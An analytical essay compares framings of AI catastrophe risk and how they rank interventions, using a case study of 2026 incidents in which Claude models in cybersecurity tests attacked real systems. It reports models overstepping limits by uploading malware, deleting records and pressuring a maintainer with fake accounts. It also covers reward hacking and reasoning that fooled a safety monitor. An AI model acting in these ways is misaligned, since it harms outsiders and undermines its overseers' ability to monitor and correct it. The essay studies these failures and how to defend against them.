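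Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if everyone replaced "accident" with a phrase meaning that the people who ran the code hadn't wanted the result. Krueger said he would, because the phrase implies there is one identifiable piece of code to run, which leaves out many of the ways things could go wrong. He also insisted that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

Byrnes's distinction is useful for correcting newcomers but too coarse for choosing interventions. A comment below *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests a finer scale from law. The table applies it to an invented case in which a company releases an AI agent that wipes hospital records, and adds remedies that might suit each level.

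| Level of fault | What the company wanted or knew | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted to wipe the records | Criminal law, limits on access to AI |
| Oblique intent | It wanted something else but knew this would be a side effect | A ban on that use |
| Recklessness | It knew this might happen and went ahead | Licensing, strict liability |
| Negligence | It should have known but never checked | Compulsory testing |
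| Accident | It had no reasonable way of knowing | Research, backups |

The middle three levels fall between misuse and accident, and structure covers only some of them. For example, the founder of a rich company with no serious rivals might release an AI system out of curiosity, meaning no harm but knowing that it could endanger everyone. Better engineering and fairer competition would do little to prevent this, but a regulator with the power to refuse a licence could stop the release.

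### Misaligned coalitions

People also contrast misuse with misalignment, in which an AI system does harm that no human told it to cause. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping this distinction. As AI systems become better at acting on their own, someone who wants to misuse one can tell it to do something harmful. After that first instruction, it may behave much like a system that arrived at the same goal without being told.

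Richard Ngo argued that the two problems also call for much of the same technical work. Monitoring users and monitoring AI agents need similar infrastructure. A deceptive model and a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that somebody planted) both behave well until a particular input changes their behavior. An AI system that hides a harmful message for another AI system is doing something like jailbreaking, in which a person finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

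Ngo instead proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs "attempting to grab power in illegitimate ways". Such a coalition could be a terrorist group or a company that breaks the law. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, and nobody might know which. Ngo thought most technical and governance work could proceed without establishing who was in charge.

Ngo's main example on the governance side was bioweapons. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to build them usually oppose open models, which anyone can download and run. But Ngo pointed out that military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A state with such a programme will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases an open model, but open models could help everybody else prepare defences. Someone who mainly fears states might therefore want more open models.

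Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing an open model doubles the expected harm from terrorists but, by improving defences, cuts the expected harm from states by a quarter. If the expected harm starts at 1 unit from terrorists and 8 from states, the release lowers the total from 9 to 8. If it starts at 4 units from each, the release raises the total from 8 to 11. With these effects, the release helps only if the expected harm from states is initially more than four times that from terrorists.

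The example is a good reason to ask how large and well equipped an attacker is, but a weaker reason to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment, because terrorists and states that build bioweapons with AI are both misusing it. Ngo made a similar point about the scale of misaligned systems, which pose different threats on a single server in the Bahamas, in a product with a million users, or throughout a major military.

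The value of some interventions depends heavily on whether AI systems or humans lead the coalition. If AI systems lead it, alignment in the narrow sense could have prevented it. If humans lead it, systems that reliably obey their users make it more dangerous. The threat of prison might deter a human leader, but nobody knows whether any comparable threat would deter an AI system. A funder choosing between alignment research and law enforcement would need to know which kind of coalition to expect.

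Ngo's term does fit the government that uses AI against its own citizens. But people may disagree about what counts as illegitimate, especially if the government first passes a law allowing this use. The term also leaves out harms that involve no attempt to grab power. *Alignment is not all you need* lists three problems that discussions of malfunctions, misuse and misalignment often miss: races that lead even safety-minded developers to deploy unsafe AI, permanent dominance by whoever gets advanced AI first, and people's loss of leverage once AI generates all the wealth. A misaligned coalition could cause permanent dominance, but the other two problems can arise without one.

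### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive path, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative path, which doesn't require a takeover attempt, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

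Atoosa Kasirzadeh illustrated the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one financial markets collapse, riots break out, and years of faked evidence make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

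The two paths differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligent system is a single source of disruption that can reach nearly everything, and each gain makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative story, many AI systems damage different parts of society. The effects spread through particular links between those parts, such as banks' dependence on electricity, and each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next.

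A simple model shows what this implies for prevention. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 5 in each disruption and recovers 3 before the next one. After 30 disruptions it has 40 units left, and a shock that removes 40 would cause it to collapse. If it recovered 4 units each time, it would take 60 disruptions to fall to 40 units, and if it recovered 5, it would never fall that far. Preventing one disruption in five would also double the time it takes to fall to 40. Preventing only the final cyberattack would leave the society just as exposed to the next large shock.

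On this view, work against disinformation or mass surveillance can help to prevent an existential catastrophe. Funders usually treat such problems as social or ethical risks, separate from existential ones. Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to study how social harms combine, though she didn't claim that every one of them could contribute to a collapse. She also proposed different institutions for the two paths, and favoured having both. For decisive risks, she proposed central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposed many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system.

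To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gave COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly around the world, but it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Permanence is the least supported part of her argument, yet it is what makes the risk existential.

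Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answered that regulators could look for warning signs and that researchers could simulate how the disruptions interact. She left the critical thresholds for later work, though, so a funder can't yet use her account to decide which disruptions to prevent first.

Gradual disempowerment falls between her two categories because it isn't abrupt and needn't end in a collapse. Factories, banks and power stations might work better than ever while people lose their influence over them, so regulators watching for instability would see nothing wrong. Other catastrophes could fit both categories, for example if years of smaller disruptions left governments unable to resist a sudden takeover.

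### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted to shift attention towards gradual harms, but they thought these were unlikely to be existential. They worried less about a chain of attacks than about people and companies using AI to pursue their own interests, with results such as greater inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own delays, so they expect the large economic effects to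 take decades.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. It could limit what AI systems have access to, audit them, and install circuit breakers that stop them when they cross a safety threshold. These measures resemble the containment that Stix and colleagues recommend, but Kapoor and Narayanan expected control to be much easier. They argued that organisations will trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so they would never give such decisions to a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly.

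A deceptive system might pass those early trials. Kapoor and Narayanan regarded deception as an engineering problem and expected better AI to help detect it. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show its true probability to be zero. But research can also make a risk look more serious, so this is a better reason to fund the research than to assume the results will be reassuring.

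Kapoor and Narayanan were less worried than Hendrycks about competition between companies. They thought that safety had contributed to the results in the self-driving car industry, where Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Waymo led the market with a strong reputation for safety. They accepted that social media had turned out differently, partly because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has done.

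### Resilience or restricted access

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with many AI safety researchers mainly about nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or scam victims, so Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on email filters, secure browsers and staff training, which also work against human scammers.

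Kapoor and Narayanan thought that nonproliferation could make things worse. If only a few companies are allowed to have powerful AI, those companies become more powerful, and defenders lose tools that determined attackers can build for themselves. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they added that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay an attack tool by four months and hospitals need two years to secure their computers, the delay covers a sixth of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that restricting access might help in the short run.

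Kapoor and Narayanan also rejected choosing policies by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median skilled general forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Since nobody can show which group is right, they wanted policies that would do little harm if the assumptions behind them proved false. Resilience doesn't fully pass this test, since they admitted that supporting open models to build resilience could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

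Some supporters of resilience don't think AI is normal. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepted that AI might advance very rapidly and help people cause mass deaths, but argued that strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and damage freedom. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued for resilience while allowing for the arrival of superintelligence. The choice between resilience and restrictions therefore depends heavily on whether restrictions would work. Someone who thought AI was normal might still support restrictions if they reliably kept dangerous tools away from terrorists with few drawbacks.

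### How the assumptions about pace have fared

The prediction of slow economic change had held up by May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, agreed with them about the labour market. American unemployment was below 5 per cent, growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This evidence only weakly supports a prediction about decades, because the first year of a rapid transformation could look much the same.

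Faster technical progress doesn't by itself count against Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if the technology improved quickly. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues criticised Google for not releasing the instructions, code or logs, but agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

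Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's other claims are easier to dispute. In 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That looks too confident now that Chen and colleagues' agents have beaten experienced researchers at fixing well-defined alignment failures. They could still argue, as they did in 2025, that better AI can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as slow institutions.

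They also wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. By December, Amazon had given an AI agent enough access to cause the cloud outage that Chin and colleagues describe. The incident shows that a large company can give a system dangerous access before making sure it is reliable, though one incident doesn't show that adoption is rapid in general.

Slow adoption does not protect against attackers, who don't have to wait for a company to reorganise its work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged this in 2026 and warned that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. Their case for safety depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. As they note in their guide, a reader can accept their view of the economy but reject their view of safety, which is roughly what Thompson did.

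The division between normal technology and superintelligence also leaves out places where AI could spread much faster than in the rest of the economy. One is the military, which Kapoor and Narayanan excluded from their analysis. Another is AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without first turning it into a product or finding customers. A dangerous system could therefore gain extensive access inside an army or an AI company while employment and growth elsewhere still looked normal.

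## How much the choice of framing changes the ranking of interventions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents are a useful test of how much framing matters, because people can agree on what the models did and still disagree about what to fix.

### One set of incidents, three diagnoses

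All four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some records. An internal research model broke into an outsider's system but stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had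 done.

When the company first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. By September it had learned more and concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

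Someone who uses the goal-and-power framing would start with those two traits. Mythos 5 looked for money and login details that would help it finish the exercise, a small example of seeking resources to serve another goal. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under this framing, the obvious remedy is better alignment training. Anthropic had left some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including ones that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. It later trained another version with more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. The framing doesn't fit perfectly, though, because the models were pursuing a goal they had been given.

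Under the selection framing, the question is why the company released that version. Employees had found it much more usable than the version trained with the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was also producing training exercises faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. If competition caused this haste, the remedy is a rule that slows every developer, and Anthropic supports coordinated limits on the pace of development. But the evidence that competition was to blame is indirect. The two versions of Mythos 5 differed only slightly on the alignment tests used at the time, and a company with no rivals might also have chosen the one its staff preferred.

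Under the loss-of-control framing, the main failures were the open connection and the lack of a backup. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* also attributed the incidents to the configuration error rather than to a model deciding to break out. The remedy is to isolate the test environment, check the isolation before every test, and run a monitor that can stop the model. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

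| Framing | Main cause | Main remedy | What the remedy would leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-and-power | Training left the models reckless and biased | Better alignment training | An open connection that another model could misuse |
| Selection | Pressure to release usable models quickly | Rules that slow all developers | Configuration errors and flawed training at a slower pace |
| Loss of control | One error gave the models access to outside systems | Isolation, explicit limits and live monitoring | Models that behave recklessly wherever they have access |

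A separate incident shows why isolation isn't always enough. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so there was no accidental connection to close. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, but it also investigated the alignment failure.

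Some remedies make sense under more than one account of what went wrong. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. This removes one reason for the model to misbehave and makes it less likely to leave the test environment. In April, before it knew of the incidents, the company had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises and fixed them before using those exercises again. Someone worried about bad training, excessive speed or weak safeguards could have supported that freeze.

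### An illustrative calculation

The incidents show that framings can point to different remedies, but not how far apart the resulting priorities are. Some invented numbers can help with that. The three framings overlap, so a funder can't simply assign a share of the risk to each. Suppose the funder instead divides possible catastrophes into three separate pathways:

- **Deliberate takeover:** an AI system with unintended goals seizes power.
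- **Gradual displacement:** people lose their influence step by step as AI replaces them, without any system seizing power.
- **Excessive permissions:** a system that isn't trying to take over does severe damage because people gave it too much access.

The funder counts each catastrophe only once. For example, if a system seizes power using access that somebody carelessly gave it, the funder counts that only as a takeover. The incidents of 2026 would be mild examples of the permissions pathway, even though bad alignment contributed to them.

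Now suppose that each intervention would reduce the risk from each pathway by the following amounts.

| Intervention | Takeover | Displacement | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Competition rules | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Oversight with containment | 15% | 5% | 40% |

To find the total reduction, the funder multiplies each figure by that pathway's share of the risk and adds the results. If takeover accounts for 70 per cent of the risk and the other two pathways for 15 per cent each, alignment research achieves:

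0.70 × 30% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% = 23.25%

The next table gives the totals when one pathway has 70 per cent of the risk and the other two have 15 per cent each, and when all three have equal shares.

| Where most of the risk lies | Alignment research | Competition rules | Oversight with containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | **23.25%** | 13% | 17.25% |
| Displacement | 9.5% | **24%** | 11.75% |
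| Permissions | 12.25% | 13% | **31%** |
| Equal shares | 15% | 16.7% | **20%** |

The top-ranked intervention differs for each pathway. A funder who expects displacement gets about two and a half times as much value from competition rules as from alignment research.

However, a slight leaning towards one pathway may not change the decision. If the rest of the risk is split evenly between the other two pathways, alignment research ranks first only when takeover makes up more than half of the total. Competition rules rank first when displacement makes up more than about 41 per cent, and oversight ranks first when permissions make up more than 25 per cent. Someone who thinks takeover is the most likely pathway, at 45 per cent, should therefore still choose oversight.

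Oversight also has the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best choice. If the funder chooses it and most of the risk turns out to come from displacement, it removes 12.25 percentage points less risk than competition rules would have. The worst shortfall is 18.75 points for alignment research and 18 for competition rules, in both cases when most of the risk comes from permissions. These results follow from the 40 per cent figure in the first table, so they are not evidence that oversight is the best investment in reality.

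### Disagreements about what works

Two people can expect the same catastrophe and still disagree about how to prevent it. Davidson thinks truthful AI advisers could help people notice and resist a loss of influence. Someone who agrees might expect alignment research to cut the risk of displacement by 25 per cent rather than 5.

When 70 per cent of the risk comes from displacement, this one change raises the total for alignment research from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent, just below the 24 per cent for competition rules. Alignment research would overtake competition rules if it cut displacement by 26 per cent. With equal shares, its total rises from 15 to 21.7 per cent, which moves it from last place to first.

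Disagreement about the effects of interventions can be mistaken for disagreement about framing. Two funders who both fear displacement could reasonably support different interventions because they estimate the effects differently. Someone who fears takeover and someone who fears displacement could also both choose alignment research. It would help to ask people separately which pathway they expect and how much they think each intervention would change it.

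Researchers can already collect some evidence about effects, but it is hard to turn into figures like those in the table. In a simulated version of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company suspects that improved training explains much of the difference. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Nobody knows how often they would act harmfully in a real system, let alone how much the change reduces the risk of a takeover.

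### Pathways missing from the list

The calculation treats the three pathways as the whole risk. In a reply to critics, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention a danger that fits none of them, which is that the United States and China might race to build powerful AI and fight a nuclear war before either succeeds.

Suppose this danger makes up 40 per cent of the total risk and the original pathways the other 60, with takeover still accounting for 70 per cent of that part. Suppose also that competition rules cut the risk of war by 30 per cent, while the other interventions don't affect it. Competition rules now reduce the total risk by 19.8 per cent, alignment research by about 14 and oversight by about 10. Competition rules have moved from last place to first, even though the funder's beliefs about the original pathways haven't changed.

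An omitted pathway doesn't always matter this much. If all three interventions had no effect on it, every total would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking wouldn't change. A funder who discovers an omitted pathway should therefore ask whether any of the interventions would work unusually well or badly against it.

### How the description of a pathway affects its judged probability

Listing more pathways can also change how likely people think each one is. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can judge the same event differently depending on how it is described. An event usually seems more likely when the description "unpacks" it into specific possibilities.

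In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on 59 hospital doctors by describing a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category an average of 50 per cent. The others saw a longer list for the same patient, which also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although the four options covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the shorter list and 16 per cent with the longer one.

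In another of their experiments, 52 expert doctors considered a patient who had suffered a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility and couldn't overlap, but the average estimates added up to 164 per cent.

Support theory expresses the judged probability of a hypothesis H, compared with its alternative A, as:

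P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a funder judges the probability of each kind of AI catastrophe by dividing the support they find for its description by the total support for all the descriptions. They find 6 units of support for takeover and 4 for "all other ways AI could cause a catastrophe", so they put the probability of takeover, given that a catastrophe happens, at 6 / 10, or 60 per cent. A colleague then replaces the vague alternative with descriptions of displacement and excessive permissions, and the funder finds 4 units of support for each. The judged probability of takeover falls to 6 / 14, or about 43 per cent.

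That is enough to change the ranking in the original calculation. If takeover accounts for 60 per cent of the risk and the others for 20 per cent each, alignment research comes first, reducing risk by 21 per cent against 18 per cent for oversight. After the unpacking, oversight comes first, with a reduction of 19.3 per cent against 17.1 per cent for alignment research. The funder has learned nothing new about AI, unless the descriptions reminded them of dangers they had overlooked.

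A report that describes five ways AI could seize power but gives "social disruption" a single line will probably make takeover seem more likely. Carlsmith's estimate has a different structure because it multiplies the probabilities of six premises that must all come true for a catastrophe to happen, rather than listing alternative ways it could happen.

Redelmeier and colleagues also found that naming more possible diagnoses affected decisions. They asked 148 medical students whether to order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent recommended the scan. When it also named four other conditions, 32 per cent did. Most students in both groups still decided against the scan. None of these experiments concerned AI, so they don't show how much unpacking would change a funder's budget.

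More detail doesn't guarantee better estimates. In the heart attack experiment, every group overestimated the outcome it was asked about, compared with published figures. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A funder could ask advocates of each framing to describe the same number of scenarios at the same length before anyone estimates probabilities.

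### Cost and diminishing returns

The intervention that reduces total risk the most isn't necessarily the best use of money. In the earlier case where takeover makes up 70 per cent of the risk, suppose that alignment research costs $2 billion, oversight costs $1 billion and competition rules cost $200 million. For every $100 million, alignment research removes about 1.2 per cent of the risk, oversight 1.7 per cent and competition rules 6.5 per cent. This reverses the ranking by total reduction, so a funder who fears takeover most might still pay for competition rules first.

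The ranking of interventions depends heavily on whose costs are counted. A funder might spend little campaigning for a rule that greatly burdens companies and their customers, for example by delaying a useful medical system. Safety work inside a company also has hidden costs. Besides freezing changes to its training exercises, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during 2026 and paused most new features.

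Returns also tend to fall as spending rises, because funders usually pay for the most promising projects first. Suppose all three interventions cost the same, the first grant to an intervention achieves half of the intervention's total reduction, and each further grant achieves half of what is left. A funder with four equal grants would spend them in the following order. The figures show each grant's reduction, ignoring any effect of one intervention on another.

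| Where most of the risk lies | First grant | Second grant | Third grant | Fourth grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Alignment, 11.6% | Oversight, 8.6% | Competition, 6.5% | Alignment, 5.8% |
| Displacement | Competition, 12% | Competition, 6% | Oversight, 5.9% | Alignment, 4.8% |
| Permissions | Oversight, 15.5% | Oversight, 7.8% | Competition, 6.5% | Alignment, 6.1% |

All three funders would make one grant to each intervention and disagree only about where the fourth grant should go. If each could afford just one grant, each would choose a different intervention. A framing may therefore matter more to a small foundation, or to a researcher choosing a career, than to a government that can pay for many interventions at once.

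Some interventions don't have diminishing returns. A treaty to slow AI development might achieve very little until the last major country joins, and then a lot. If a quarter of the budget isn't enough to bring that country in, the money may be wasted. In that case a funder should either commit enough to succeed or spend nothing on the treaty.

### Interventions that strengthen or replace one another

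Adding up reductions also gives the wrong answer when interventions act on the same danger. In the original example, alignment research cuts the risk of takeover by 30 per cent and oversight cuts it by 15 per cent. If they work independently, the remaining risk is 0.70 × 0.85, or 59.5 per cent of the original. Together they remove 40.5 per cent of the risk, rather than the 45 per cent that addition gives.

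If oversight stopped only the systems that alignment research would have fixed anyway, the two together would remove just 30 per cent of the risk. A funder who had already paid for the research would then gain nothing from adding oversight on that pathway.

Interventions can also make each other more effective. In February 2026, for example, oversight of training helped Anthropic improve a model's alignment. Anthropic saw signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so the company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises before continuing.

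Competition rules could do something similar by giving researchers more time. Suppose the extra time lets alignment research cut the risk of takeover by 45 per cent instead of 30, and the rules themselves still cut it by 10 per cent. Together they cut the risk by 50.5 per cent, which is 20.5 percentage points more than alignment research would have achieved alone. Independent oversight would add 10.5 points. Someone who sees the danger entirely as power-seeking AI could therefore rank competition rules second, even though those rules have the smallest direct effect on takeover.

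Sometimes one safety measure damages another. For example, rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning in training might teach it to hide its real thinking. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. When it later added a live monitor to some training exercises, it modified the monitor to keep models from learning to evade it.

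### Safety layers that fail together

A common way to think about several safeguards at once is the "Swiss cheese" model. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies this model to existential risk from AI. It has four layers, and humanity survives if any one of them works:

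- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy humanity.

The total risk is the chance that every layer fails. Writing F₁ to F₄ for the failures in that order:

P(destruction) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

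The vertical bar means "given that". Each estimate takes the failure of the earlier layers into account, because a world that failed to ban dangerous research may also be worse at making AI safe. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the total risk is 6.25 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues also describe an "alignment fan", who puts the total risk at 21.6 per cent, and a "cultural plateau fan", who has more faith in a ban and puts it at 47.9 per cent. The next table shows how much each person's total would fall if one layer's chance of working rose by ten percentage points. It leaves out scientific barriers, which policy can't do much about.

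| Layer | Alignment fan: chance of failure | Fall in total risk | Ban supporter: chance of failure | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 80% | 12.5% | 70% | 14.3% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Oversight | 60% | 16.7% | 90% | 11.1% |

They disagree about which layer to strengthen first, but the ban supporter would lose little by working on alignment. They disagree much less about the ranking than about the total risk. As with Carlsmith's factors, though, ten percentage points may be harder to gain in some layers than in others.

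Leonard Dung objected that the list of survival stories might be incomplete, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. One missing story might be that aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point but doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. A missing layer that fails 80 per cent of the time would cut the alignment fan's total from 21.6 to 17.3 per cent. It wouldn't change the order of the other layers, as long as work on them didn't affect the missing one.

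The protection gained by combining safety techniques depends heavily on whether they fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the chance of total failure is still 10 per cent, and nine of them add no protection.

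Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. One is a developer's unwillingness to pay the extra cost of safety. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company skips both alignment work and oversight to save money. If it does the work, each fails independently 30 per cent of the time. The chance that neither protects anyone is:

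0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 27.2%

Halving oversight's failure rate lowers this to 23.6 per cent. A rule that halves the chance of skipping both lowers it to 18.1 per cent. The selection framing is valuable here because it draws attention to a cause that can defeat several technical safeguards at once.

The 2026 incidents include a real example of dependent layers, in which the bias that led Mythos 5 to misbehave also weakened the check on its behaviour. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews records after the event would have caught the model. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

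Hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't solve the problem. In the internal research model incident, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. A developer could instead run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all these cases, so the layers weren't completely dependent on each other.

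Using another company's model as a monitor may not make the monitor independent either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the separate AISI incident. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was attacking were simulated, and they found similar results in models from other developers. They warned that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. They didn't test whether those other models would accept the same reasoning when acting as monitors, so a developer should check this before relying on one.

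Dung and Mai argue that funders should often prefer a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of existing safeguards to a more reliable one that shares them. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a new technique also fails 10 per cent of the time, including in half of the cases where the existing safeguard fails, the two fail together 5 per cent of the time. A cruder technique that fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the existing safeguard, is a better addition because the two fail together only 3 per cent of the time.

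### When one layer weakens another

Layers can also work against each other over time, because better oversight can prevent the shock that might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology hadn't stopped it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and ten years later a system that can get past the same technology destroys humanity.

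This is a possible drawback of preventing accidents, but rarely a good reason to let one happen. The accident would certainly harm the city, but it might not lead to a ban, or the ban might not last. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to push for a ban after an accident, and in their reply to critics they said that nothing in the proposal supports causing an accident. Near misses could also help, since they can alarm people without killing anyone.

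They make a similar point about alignment and oversight. If AI systems come to have interests of their own, strict attempts to dominate them might give them a reason to resist, whereas treating them as partners might make peaceful coexistence more likely. A funder who finds this plausible would have to consider whether a new control method makes the alignment layer less reliable.

Anthropic called the incidents of 2026 valuable warning shots. But Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to encourage a ban only if AI clearly caused it and nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. They also expect people to be tempted to blame human error, which the configuration error makes easy here. Someone who stops at that explanation will see a reason to fix the test environment but little reason to slow AI development.

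## Whether framing changes which policies people support

A funder who reasons consistently from a danger to a remedy can calculate a budget. Most people don't reason that way about AI, and reading a frightening article may not change which policies they support.

Reading about AI systems escaping human control could make people worry more about AI, give it more weight than crime or health care when they vote, or support government action on it in general. None of these responses shows which they would fund with a limited budget: alignment research, competition policy or containment. Researchers have measured that choice less than the other responses, although it matters most to funders.

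Experiments on other subjects show that feeling closer to a risk and supporting related policies can rise by different amounts. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. The researchers ran two experiments, one on cuts to science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cyberattacks with 894. People who wrote their own story felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's story on the same issue, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Their support for related policies was also higher, but by only 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.54 in the second. The policy questions differed between the experiments, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, we can't assume that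 a given rise in worry will produce a fixed rise in political support.

### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other worries

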